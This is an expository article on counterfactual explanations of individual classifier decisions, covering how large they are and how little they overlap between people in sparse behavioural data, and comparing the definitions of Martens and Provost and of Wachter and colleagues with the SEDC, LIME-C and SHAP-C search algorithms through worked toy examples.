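# Counterfactual Explanations of Individual Classifications: Their Size and Their Overlap Between People

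## Classifiers, behavioural data and explanations of one prediction

A classifier is a computer program, usually built by machine learning from past examples, that assigns each case to one of a few classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. A counterfactual explanation of a classification names a small set of the case's features that would have changed the result if they had been different. Developers use these explanations to find faults in a model, companies use them to answer customers who question a decision, and people can use them to learn which of their recorded actions led to an inference about them. For behavioural data, such as purchases or page likes, the sets are usually very small, and two people in the same class often get sets with no features in common.

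### Scores, thresholds and the default class

Most classifiers compute a score *f(x)* from the features *x* of a case and compare it with a fixed decision threshold *t*. They assign the class of interest when *f(x)* ≥ *t* and the default class otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. Each film is a feature, with the value 1 if the person has seen it and 0 if not. The model classifies a user named Sam as male because the films he has watched raise his score above the threshold.

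Both the threshold and the quantity the score measures are choices. A bank may combine the estimated probability that an applicant will fail to repay with the interest rate, and lend to a risky applicant because the rate is high. For this reason, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, separate the prediction from the decision. Refusing someone credit is not the same as predicting that they will fail to repay, and a feature that greatly changes the prediction may not change the decision.

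The two classes also need different kinds of explanation. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied a classifier that helps advertisers avoid web pages with adult content. "Adult" is the class of interest, and a page without enough evidence for that class falls into the default class, "non-adult". One can explain an "adult" classification by pointing to words on the page. A "non-adult" classification often can't be explained this way, because the page lacked all of the many word combinations that would have made it "adult". Research on counterfactual explanations therefore deals mostly with the class of interest. Some default classifications can still be explained. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a fraud system that allows a card payment made abroad because the cardholder had reported a trip.

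### A wide and mostly empty table

Behavioural data record what people do, such as the pages they like, the sites they visit and the shops they pay. A classifier takes these data as a table with one row per person and one column per page, site or shop. The table is very wide, and almost every cell is zero. In the best-known Facebook data set, the average user had liked 170 of 55,814 pages, a figure that Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021) quote in *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, their study of personality predictions from bank transactions. About 99.7 percent of the cells in an average user's row are therefore zero. The non-zero cells are that user's active features. For comparison with the 55,814 columns, Martens and Provost put the median number of variables in a popular collection of benchmark data sets at 18.5.

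The bank data are less sparse. The transactions fall into only 285 spending categories, and the median customer spent money in 43 of them.

Discarding most of the columns before training the model tends to make its predictions less accurate. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, cite earlier comparisons in which selecting features, compressing them and penalising the model for using many of them each made predictions worse. One of those comparisons covered 41 behavioural data sets and found that many features contribute to the predictions. The useful information is therefore spread over thousands of columns, each of which concerns few people.

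### Why a list of top features leaves most people out

People usually describe a model by listing the features with the largest weights. For the Facebook model that predicted intelligence, the strongest signs of a high score included liking "Science", "The Colbert Report" and "Curly Fries". How many predictions such a list helps explain depends on the coverage of its features, meaning the number of people for whom each feature is active. If the average user likes 0.3 percent of the pages, then the average page has likes from 0.3 percent of the users, and at most 3 percent of users have liked anything on a list of ten average pages. Popular pages have more likes, but most of the people whom the model rates as highly intelligent may still never have liked any of the listed pages, in which case the list doesn't explain their predictions.

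In *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) attribute the problem to the weights, which do not reflect how often a feature is present. They propose two other rankings and report that these give about double the return of a list of high-weight features.

Martens and Provost measured this problem on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They ranked the words by their weight in a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, and counted how many words from the top of the ranking were needed to explain a page's "adult" classification. Explaining half of the pages took more than 2,000 words. "Porn" ranked below about 700 other words, and "xxx" below more than 10,000.

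They thought the cause could be either that each page needs a great many words to explain it or that the words differ greatly from page to page. They leaned towards the second because the table of pages and words is so sparse. However, their test counts a page as explained only when every word of some explanation is on the list, so a page whose only explanation has five listed words and one unlisted word counts as unexplained. The figure of 2,000 therefore depends on both the length of the explanations and their variety.

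### Explaining the model and explaining one verdict

A global explanation, such as a list of top features, describes how the model behaves over all cases. A local explanation accounts for the model's decision in a single case. Credit scoring needs both. Before a bank puts a model into service, regulators often require the bank to be able to justify every decision the model might make, and a general rule such as "we refuse applicants with a low income who ask for a large loan" meets that requirement. A customer who has just been refused wants to know what in her application led to the refusal.

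Another common global method, rule extraction, trains a small decision tree to imitate the complicated model. On sparse data the tree tends to be unreadable or inaccurate. Martens and Provost extracted a tree with 327 nodes from their web-page classifier, and it still matched only 87 percent of the classifier's predictions. Even a good global explanation does not provide a local one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter across the whole model may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa.

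### Importance weights and counterfactuals

The two main forms of local explanation are importance weights and counterfactual explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) illustrates them with a Mr Smith whose bank has refused him a loan. An importance weight indicates that his low income was relevant to the refusal, while a counterfactual explanation states that he would have received the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more.

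LIME, a method developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, computes importance weights for the features of a case. It makes many copies of the case, removes a random selection of the active features from each, and records the model's score for every copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores, keeping only a handful of features and counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The coefficients of this linear model are the importance weights. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get weights in favour of that prediction, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against it.

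SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides up the score exactly. It starts from the average prediction φ₀, the best guess about someone of whom nothing is known, and assigns each of the *M* features a weight so that the total equals this person's score:

*f(x)* = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

SHAP finds the weights by adding the person's features one at a time and measuring how much each addition changes the score. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With many features there are too many orders to try, so in practice the software uses a sample.

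Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a toy example in which such weights do not match the features' effect on the verdict. Three features *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1, each has a reference value of 0, and the threshold is 1. The score is *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc*, or 22. SHAP gives *c* the largest weight, 10, against 6 each for *a* and *b*. Yet *c* has no effect on the verdict, because without it the score is 2, which is still above the threshold. The score falls below 1 only if both *a* and *b* are removed.

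Computing the weights for the verdict instead of the score fixes this. A second toy case, in which the score is *a* times *b*, shows that something is still missing.

| Score | Weights for the verdict (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Sets whose removal changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc* | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | *a* and *b* together |
| *ab* | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | *a* alone, or *b* alone |

The weights are identical, but a person would have to change two things under the first rule and only one under the second. Under the second rule, the same person also has two correct explanations that share no feature, so explanations can fail to overlap even for one person.

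These examples are artificial, and Provost helped to invent the counterfactual approach that does better in them. According to the paper, importance weights were designed to explain scores, and they work for that purpose. A doctor weighing a flu prediction may well want to know how strongly each symptom counted, but a counterfactual explains more directly what produced the verdict. It also contains only the features needed to change the verdict, so nobody has to decide how many to show, as they do with weights.

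### Where the idea came from

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis explained counterfactual statements through the closest possible world in which things turn out otherwise. Martens and Provost applied the idea to document classification in 2014, defining an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the document changes its class. For one page in their study, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain the word "welcome".

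Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions under the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, without requiring companies to disclose how their models work. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because his income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. They argued that such an explanation could help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

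Researchers disagree about who introduced counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers with algorithms for producing them, credits the 2017 article by Wachter and colleagues, while Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit the 2014 article by Martens and Provost. Wachter and colleagues named Martens and Provost's work as the closest earlier work in machine learning, but thought the method was specific to documents and hard to extend to quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call that reading mistaken, and they extend the method by letting the user set a feature to any sensible reference value, such as the average, where Martens and Provost always used zero.

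The two methods differ in how they alter a case. Wachter and colleagues look for the nearest altered case that gets the desired result, and their explanation includes the new values, such as a new income. Martens and Provost remove evidence and check whether the classification changes. Removal suits data on likes and visits, where it means treating a page that Sam liked as one he did not like. Similarly, if "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible" are removed from his list of films, the classifier no longer labels him male.

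### Short explanations with little in common

Sam's explanation, with three films, is a typical size. Ramon and colleagues write in the spending study that earlier work on large behavioural and text data found explanations of a handful to a few dozen features. They also report that, among people the model classed as highly neurotic, most pairs of their own explanations had no feature in common.

Sparse data affects both the size and the overlap of explanations, whichever algorithm produces them. An explanation that can only remove active features cannot be longer than the person's own record. Even one that listed every page an average Facebook user had liked would cover only 0.3 percent of the columns, so covering a small share of the table is weak evidence that an explanation is short. Sparsity also limits overlap. If likes were spread evenly and at random over the 55,814 pages, two users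 with 170 likes each would have about 0.5 liked pages in common on average. The true figure is higher because likes cluster on popular pages and users have similar tastes, but many pairs of users still share few likes.

Two people's explanations may therefore fail to overlap for several reasons. The classifier may have put them in the same class because of quite different behaviour. Each person may have many valid explanations, some of them shared, and the algorithm may have happened to return two that differ. Or the explanations may be so short, and the features so many, that they would rarely overlap whatever the people were like.

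## What counts as a minimal explanation

Whether an algorithm has picked one of many valid explanations depends on the definition of validity. Martens and Provost define an explanation by removal, while Wachter and colleagues define it by the nearest case. These definitions can point to different features for the same person, and the removal definition can allow several explanations that have no features in common.

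### Two conditions on a set of features

Martens and Provost set two conditions: removing the whole set of words must change the document's class, and removing only part of it must not. In the general version by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, *C(I)* is the verdict on a person *I*, and *I′(E)* is the same person with every feature in the set *E* moved to its reference value, the value that stands for missing evidence. *E* is a counterfactual explanation if and only if

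- *C(I′(E))* ≠ *C(I)*, and
- *C(I′(E′))* = *C(I)* for every proper subset *E′* of *E*.

The second condition makes the set irreducible. Without it, a person's entire record would usually count as an explanation.

Suppose someone has visited four pages, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. The visit to *p* adds 0.7 to the model's score and each of the other visits adds 0.3, for a total of 1.6. The model assigns the class when the score is 1.0 or higher. The reference value of each page is zero, meaning no visit.

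| Pages removed | Remaining score | Does the verdict change? | Is the set an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| *p*, *q* | 0.6 | Yes | No, because *p* alone is enough |
| *q*, *r* | 1.0 | No | No |
| *q*, *r*, *s* | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 16 possible subsets change the verdict: the eight that contain *p*, and {*q*, *r*, *s*}. Only {*p*} and {*q*, *r*, *s*} are irreducible.

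### Irreducible and minimum-size

An irreducible explanation need not be short. {*q*, *r*, *s*} is three times as long as {*p*}, but nothing in it is superfluous. Martens and Provost call an irreducible explanation "minimal" and use "minimum-sized" only when no shorter explanation exists, and the two words are easy to confuse. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi 2020) gives the two kinds separate names and notes that an irreducible explanation need not be minimum-size, but every minimum-size explanation is irreducible. If part of a minimum-size explanation were enough to change the verdict, that part would be a shorter explanation.

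The two explanations in the example share no pages, so two people with identical browsing histories could each receive a different one, and their pairwise overlap would be zero. An algorithm that always returned a minimum-size explanation would give both of them {*p*}. But a person can have more than one minimum-size explanation. Someone who had visited only *p* and *q* would have a score of exactly 1.0, so {*p*} and {*q*} would both qualify.

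Bertossi also uses explanation size to score individual features. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest irreducible explanation that contains it, or zero if none does. Here *p* has a responsibility of 1 and the other three pages have one third each. The features with the highest responsibility are always those in the minimum-size explanations, so someone who sees only {*p*} learns about the most responsible page but not about the other three.

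One can also ask which features were enough to guarantee the class. If this person had visited *p* and *q*, the score would have been at least 1.0 with or without *r* and *s*. The irreducible sets that guarantee the class are {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*} and {*p*, *s*}. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a known relation between these sets and the irreducible sets that change the class. Each set of one kind contains at least one feature from every set of the other kind, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

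The amount of overlap, though, depends on the type of explanation, even for one person and one model. All three guaranteeing sets contain *p*, and any two of them have a Jaccard index of one third, while the two counterfactual explanations have an index of zero.

### The nearest case with a different result

An explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues propose gives new values for some variables, with all the others unchanged, that would have produced a different score. To find the smallest such change, they keep the model fixed and search for the altered case *x′* that minimises

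λ(*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

Here *y′* is the desired score and *d* is the distance between the real case *x* and the altered one. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the desired score, and they raise it until *f(x′)* is close enough to *y′*. For the distance they suggest

*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over all features *k*. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation: take how far each person's value lies from the median of feature *k*, and then take the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person.

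The formula uses absolute differences because minimizing them tends to leave most features unchanged. Suppose the four features recorded the time spent on each page, the person had spent an hour on each, and each page's contribution to the score were proportional to the time. The score must fall by just over 0.6 for the person to leave the class. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in time, the nearest case outside the class cuts only the time on *p*, to just under nine minutes, so the explanation has one feature. If the distance is the sum of the squared changes, the nearest case cuts *p* to about 27 minutes and each of the other pages to about 46, so the explanation has four features.

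Wachter and colleagues show the same effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. For one white student with a GPA of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48.0 and an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction average. None of the answers changed the student's race, but the GPA and LSAT score they gave depended heavily on how distance was measured.

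| Distance used | GPA in the nearest case | LSAT score in the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by the standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by the median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Plain squared distance produced a GPA of −1.6, which no student can have. This happened because GPAs cover a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so even an absurd change in GPA counted as small. Only the third distance gave an explanation that changed only one feature. Wachter and colleagues call this distance a sensible first choice that users should adapt to their subject. They add that several different nearby cases may help a person more than the nearest one alone.

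On yes-or-no data the two definitions can give the same explanation. If the distance is the number of changed features, and only removals are allowed, the nearest case is the one left after removing a minimum-size explanation. In the example, that is the record without *p*. The set {*q*, *r*, *s*} also satisfies the set definition, but removing it takes three changes, so the resulting record is not the nearest. If a change to *p* counted as 4 and a change to any other page as 1, the record without *q*, *r* and *s* would be the nearest instead.

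The definitions also differ on actions the person never took. Suppose a fifth page, *u*, lowers the score by 0.7. Visiting it would have brought the score down to 0.9, and this counts as one change, just as not visiting *p* does. The nearest-case definition allows this answer, but a definition that only removes active features does not. Where features are quantities, the set definition changes each one to its reference value, while the nearest-case definition changes it only as far as necessary.

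The suggested distance also fails for behavioural data when fewer than half of all people have visited a page, because the page's median and median absolute deviation are then both zero, and the formula divides by the latter. This happens for nearly every column in a table of page likes, so finding a nearest case there requires scaling the distance in some other way.

### What a feature is changed to

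Most models require a number for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. Martens and Provost use zero, which suits words, likes and visits, and an explanation then means "had you not done this". Zero makes less sense for income or for the country where a card payment was made. For the payment, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest using the country where the cardholder lives. For income they often use the average, so the explanation for a refused loan is that the applicant earns less than average.

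In the spending study, Ramon and colleagues replaced each value with that feature's median in the training data. Many of the features were the share of a customer's spending that went to a particular category. Because a customer can be above or below the median, an explanation can mean "had you spent less on this" or "had you spent more on this". It can also include categories in which the customer spent nothing, so the length of the customer's record no longer limits the length of the explanation.

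For most categories, moving a customer's spending to the median was the same as setting it to zero. The median for a category is zero whenever more than half of the customers spent nothing in it. The average customer in the study used about 44 of the 285 categories, so at most 87 categories could have had a median above zero.

A different reference value can change both the number of explanations and their size. In the version of the example with an hour on each page, suppose the reference value for *p* is half an hour and the others stay at zero. Moving *p* to its reference value now lowers the score only to 1.25, so {*p*} is no longer an explanation. There are now four irreducible sets instead of two, namely {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*}, {*p*, *s*} and {*q*, *r*, *s*}. The minimum size has risen from one to two, although the model and the person are the same.

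Ramon and colleagues therefore ask researchers and practitioners to state which replacement values they use. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that this choice also changed the explanations of simulated decisions on real loan applications. Explanation sizes from studies that use different replacement values are not directly comparable.

### Why default verdicts are hard to explain

Someone who has visited only *q* has a score of 0.3 and falls into the default class. Removing *q* lowers the score further, so removing active features cannot change the class, and the set definition gives no explanation. An explanation would have to add pages instead. This is easy with only four pages, where visiting *p* as well would have raised the score to 1.0. But the 55,814 Facebook pages form about 1.6 billion pairs, not counting larger sets, and few of the possible additions would tell the person much.

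Martens and Provost think that people who ask about a default verdict usually believe the model has missed a case and want to know how to correct it, rather than why it gave that verdict. The paper suggests letting users tell the system why the page belongs in the class, or retraining the model on selected cases that people have labeled.

Removal does work when something in the record counts against the class, like the cardholder's reported trip. Someone who had visited *p*, *q*, *r* and the score-lowering page *u* would score 0.6, and without *u* they would score 1.3, so {*u*} explains the default verdict. Another solution is to train a second model. For each personality trait, Ramon and colleagues built one model to identify people with high scores and another to identify those with low scores, so each end of the scale is a class of interest with its own evidence.

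### What importance weights leave out

SHAP's averaging explains why *c* had the largest weight in the first toy case of Fernández-Loría and colleagues without affecting the verdict. The score is *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc*, and the three features can be added in six orders. Adding *c* raises the score by 20 in the two orders where it comes last, by 10 in the two where it comes second, and by nothing in the two where it comes first. So *c* raises the score only when *a* or *b* is already present, and either one alone is enough to reach the threshold of 1.

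Weights computed for the verdict avoid this error, but a third toy case shows that they can fail in the opposite direction. The score is now

*a* + *b* − 2*ab* − *ac* − *bc* + 3*abc*

The verdict is 1 when all three features are present, and removing any one of them changes it to 0. There are therefore three explanations, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*}. The weights are 0.5 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0 for *c*, the same as in the two earlier cases. Adding *c* last changes the verdict from 0 to 1, adding it second changes the verdict from 1 to 0, and adding it first has no effect, so its effects average to zero. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant.

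This function also shows that removing more features can undo a change in the verdict. Removing *a* changes the verdict, but removing both *a* and *c* returns the score to 1. To confirm that a set is irreducible in models with such interactions, one has to check all of its subsets, since testing each feature on its own may not be enough.

The four-page example shows that two verdicts can have the same SHAP weights but different explanations, even in a model that simply adds. The weights for the verdict are 0.75 for *p* and about 0.08 for each of the other pages. Lowering the decision threshold from 1.0 to 0.7 leaves these weights unchanged but replaces every explanation. Removing *p* alone leaves a score of 0.9, and removing *q*, *r* and *s* leaves 0.7, so both scores now meet the threshold and the verdict stands. The explanations are now {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*} and {*p*, *s*}. To avoid the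 verdict, a person would have had to not visit two pages instead of one.

Létoffé and colleagues give a still simpler example, a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs a number. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. For someone with both features at 1, only a change to the first can alter the output, yet SHAP gives the first feature a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the error to SHAP's use of the expected output when some features are known and the rest vary. They propose keeping the Shapley formula but applying it instead to a quantity based on the sets of features that guarantee the output. Importance weights therefore need not be wrong in this way, although any single list of weights still merges several explanations into one.

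### Causes of the output and causes in a life

Both definitions concern what causes the model's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that this kind of cause is unusually easy to establish, because one can change the input, run the model again and look at the result. The test doesn't show how the person came to visit the pages, or whether the pages have anything to do with the trait the model predicts. Wachter and colleagues compare this to believing someone is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn, where the star sign explains the belief but doesn't make the person trustworthy.

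The calculation also ignores how a person's actions depend on one another. Someone who had never found page *p* might not have found *q* either, since *p* may link to it, but the calculation removes *p* and leaves *q* in place. Wachter and colleagues accept this deliberately because an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that treating the variables as independent is reasonable for a person checking a record for mistakes, because one entry can be wrong while the others are right. It is less suitable for advice on what to do next.

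A feature may have influenced the verdict even if an explanation omits it. The explanation {*p*} is complete and correct, but changing *q*, *r* and *s* together could also have changed the verdict. In the law-school example, the explanations for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A white student who saw only their own explanation could easily have concluded that the model ignored race.

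### Which properties can hold together

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask which desirable properties an explanation method can have at the same time. They state nine properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. They also prove that at least one method exists for each combination that these results and the logical links between the properties leave possible.

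No method can guarantee, for every classifier, that it will find an explanation, never return an empty one, use only the person's own feature values, and give the same explanations to everyone in the same class. An explanation that two people share must consist of values they both have, so if members of a class have nothing in common, only the empty set is left. This framework also counts "did not visit" as a value, and most people share many such values. If explanations use only active features, the requirements conflict much more easily, whenever two people in the class have no visited page in common.

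This result is about guarantees, and it may not apply to a particular classifier. With only the four pages *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, nobody can reach 1.0 without *p*, so {*p*} is a valid explanation for every member of the class. If we add a page *v* that is worth 1.0 by itself, someone who visited only *v* is also in the class, and {*v*} is their only explanation. The person who visited the four original pages never visited *v*, so no algorithm could make the two people's explanations overlap. Whenever a model has separate routes into a class, some of the lack of overlap comes from the model and the people rather than the search. Measurements would be needed to find out how common such routes are in real models.

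Explaining a classification by the values the person would have needed to add does not solve the problem. Amgoud and Cooper prove a matching result for explanations made up entirely of new values. It holds because the members of a class may already have every possible value between them.

Another of the impossible combinations includes the requirement that an explanation be a set of the person's own values such that changing all of them, to any new values, would change the verdict. Amgoud and Cooper show with a small example that such a set need not exist. A classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would choose the mountains if the friend liked skiing instead, but still the cinema if the friend liked climbing. Hot weather would change the choice to the beach, but mild weather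 would not change it. Changing both features does not guarantee a different outing either, because on a mild day the classifier also chooses the cinema for a friend who likes skiing.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation by the properties they satisfy. Methods that look for irreducible sets of changes, the fewest changes or the nearest case all produce the least demanding type, which guarantees only that one altered version of the person gets a different verdict. This is hardly a limitation for likes and visits, since a person either visited a page or didn't. It matters more for amounts of money. An explanation that moves a customer's restaurant spending to the median shows that the verdict would differ at the median, but not what would happen if the customer spent half as much or nothing.

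## How the explanations are computed

The definitions specify which sets of features count as explanations, but not how to find one. A person with *m* active features has 2ᵐ possible sets. When several are valid explanations, the order in which a program tries them determines which one the person gets.

### Complete search

The simplest method tries sets of active features in order of size. It removes each feature on its own and reruns the classifier, then does the same for every pair, every set of three, and so on until the verdict changes. The set it finds is always minimum-size, because it has already tried every smaller one.

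The drawback is the number of sets. Ramon and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of algorithms, give an example from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. A logistic regression model had classified a user as male. The user had watched 34 films, and the smallest explanation contained six of them. The number of ways to choose six films out of 34 is

(34 × 33 × 32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 968,330,880 / 720 = 1,344,904

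The sets of one to five films add another 331,211. The search took 116.92 minutes, or about four milliseconds per set. For a second user, who had watched 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round, which involved about 20.8 million sets. This user has about 14.9 billion six-film sets, and checking them at the same speed would take about two years.

Martens and Provost's formula counts every order of removal separately, so it overstates the work for six features by a factor of 720. They too conclude that complete search is impractical for most documents. Complete search can still work for short records, such as search queries and tweets, or where a very short explanation exists.

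### SEDC, step by step

Martens and Provost published a faster method together with their definition. They called it SEDC, short for Search for Explanations for Document Classification, though it works on any data where one can remove features. It needs the model's score as well as its verdict, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Remove each active feature on its own and record the new score. If the verdict changes, that feature is an explanation.
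2. Among the sets that did not change the verdict, pick the one that left the lowest score.
3. Add each remaining active feature to that set in turn, and score the results. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found, since it could not be irreducible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed limit, originally 30 rounds.
5. Check whether part of an explanation would have been enough, and if so keep only that part.

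The person who visited *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* has a score of 1.6, and the threshold is 1.0. Removing *p* leaves 0.9, so {*p*} is an explanation after the first round. Removing any other single page leaves 1.3. The search picks one of those pages, say *q*, and skips {*p*, *q*}. Removing {*q*, *r*} or {*q*, *s*} leaves exactly 1.0, which is not below the threshold. The search then extends {*q*, *r*} to {*q*, *r*, *s*}, which leaves 0.7 and is the second explanation. It finds both explanations after scoring seven of the 16 sets.

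Ramon and colleagues stop the search at the first explanation, so their version would return only {*p*}. It allows at most 50 rounds and 30 features. If several sets change the classification in the same round, it returns the one that lowers the score most.

### Why SEDC is optimal for linear models

A linear model computes the score as β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …, where each β is a fixed weight. Setting feature *j* to zero lowers the score by β*ⱼxⱼ*, regardless of which other features have been removed. SEDC therefore removes features in descending order of β*ⱼxⱼ*.

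Suppose the verdict changes for the first time after *k* removals. Then removing the *k* − 1 largest contributions did not change it. No other *k* − 1 features could have lowered the score by more, so no set of that size or smaller is an explanation, and *k* is the minimum size. Martens and Provost prove this for features that are either present or absent, and for numerical ones such as word counts, where zero means the word is absent. The proof also covers models that pass the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does. It also holds for a reference value *rⱼ* other than zero, in which case the contribution becomes β*ⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *rⱼ*) and the rest of the argument stays the same.

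The MovieLens model was a logistic regression, so SEDC would have found a six-film explanation after scoring 189 sets (34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29). A complete search would have had to check up to 1.7 million sets.

With a linear model and yes-or-no data, a feature contributes the same amount for everyone who has it, so SEDC ranks the features in the same order for everyone. Two people with the same heaviest active feature will therefore both have it in their explanations. If their explanations share no features, then, apart from ties, at least one of them lacks the other's heaviest feature, so the lack of overlap reflects a real difference between their records. They may still have other valid explanations that overlap but that SEDC did not return.

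### How SEDC can go wrong

With non-linear models, the effect of removing a feature depends on which other features have been removed, so starting with the feature that lowers the score most may be a poor choice. In the first toy case of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the score is *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc* and the threshold is 1. Removing *c* lowers the score most at first, but the only explanation is {*a*, *b*}.

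| Set removed | Remaining score | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 11 | No |
| *b* | 11 | No |
| *c* | 2 | No |
| *a*, *c* | 1 | No |
| *b*, *c* | 1 | No |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | Yes |

SEDC begins with *c*, because removing it leaves the lowest score, although *c* has no influence on the verdict. It ends with all three features without having tried {*a*, *b*}. Fernández-Loría and colleagues correct this with a final check that tests every subset of the set found, which shows that *a* and *b* are enough. For an explanation with 30 features, this check would test about a billion subsets. Ramon and colleagues do not guarantee that their version returns irreducible sets. Martens and Provost did use a check, but it never removed a word in their data.

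The check cannot find a smaller explanation that consists of different features. Suppose a model adds 3 points if someone has visited the desktop or mobile version of a news site, or both, and 1 point for each of three other pages. Someone who has visited everything scores 6, and the threshold is 4. Removing one version of the news site doesn't change the score, because the other version still adds the 3 points. SEDC therefore removes the three other pages one after another, which leaves a score of 3. That explanation is irreducible, but removing just the two versions of the news site would also have left a score of 3.

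Martens and Provost looked for shorter explanations by swapping two words of an explanation for one other word, three words for two others, and so on up to five. The swaps shortened fewer than 1 percent of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation. They left this step out of their main results. Their models were support vector machines, an older type of classifier, so the 1 percent figure may not hold for neural networks.

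A third problem arises when no single removal changes the score. SEDC then continues with an arbitrary feature. According to Ramon and colleagues, this is why it sometimes reached the limit of 50 rounds on non-linear models without finding an explanation.

The shortest explanation is not always the most useful, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a cost to each change. The search then divides each fall in the score by the cost of the change. In their example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. It does not help him to learn that the system would not have warned him if he were a woman. If changing sex has an infinite cost, the search looks instead for combinations of lower-cost changes, such as changes to several daily habits. Two people with the same record can then get different explanations if they assign different costs.

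### LIME-C and SHAP-C

Ramon and colleagues built two more methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, from LIME and SHAP. The C stands for "counterfactual". Both methods first compute importance weights for the person's active features, using 5,000 altered copies of the record. They then remove features cumulatively, starting with the largest weight, and rerun the classifier after each removal until the classification changes. The search ends unsuccessfully after 30 features, or when only features with negative weights remain.

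LIME makes its copies by removing features at random, while SHAP starts with copies that keep almost all of the features or almost none, since these have the most weight in its formula.

On the first toy case, SHAP-C makes the same mistake as SEDC. SHAP gives *c* the largest weight, so SHAP-C removes *c* first and, with no final check, returns all three features. On the news-site model, SHAP-C does better than SEDC. The desktop version adds 3 points in the half of all orders where it comes before the mobile version and nothing in the other half, so its weight is 1.5. The mobile version has the same weight, and the other pages have 1 each. SHAP-C therefore removes the two versions first and finds the two-feature explanation that SEDC missed, though neither method is better on every non-linear model.

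Both methods can also give different answers when run twice on the same person with the same model. The MovieLens user's 34 films allow about 17 billion altered records, and each run draws only 5,000 of them at random. The weights therefore differ slightly between runs, and features with similar weights can swap ranks. In the four-page example with the threshold lowered to 0.7, the valid explanations are {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*} and {*p*, *s*}. The pages *q*, *r* and *s* are equally important, so a tiny sampling error can decide which of them ranks second. One run may return {*p*, *q*} and the next {*p*, *r*}, with an overlap of one third.

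Ramon and colleagues ran both methods five times and averaged the results, while SEDC follows the same steps every time. Using more copies makes the weights more stable but takes longer. On fraud data, SHAP with 5,000 copies gave every feature a weight of zero in cases with more than 12 active features, and 7,000 copies solved the problem. The running time of both methods hardly depends on the length of the explanation, whereas SEDC slows down when it has to remove many features.

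### Gradients and trained generators

The methods described so far remove features. To find the nearest case with a different result, a program instead has to minimise the loss, a quantity defined by Wachter and colleagues. It usually does this by gradient descent. The program works out, for each feature, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

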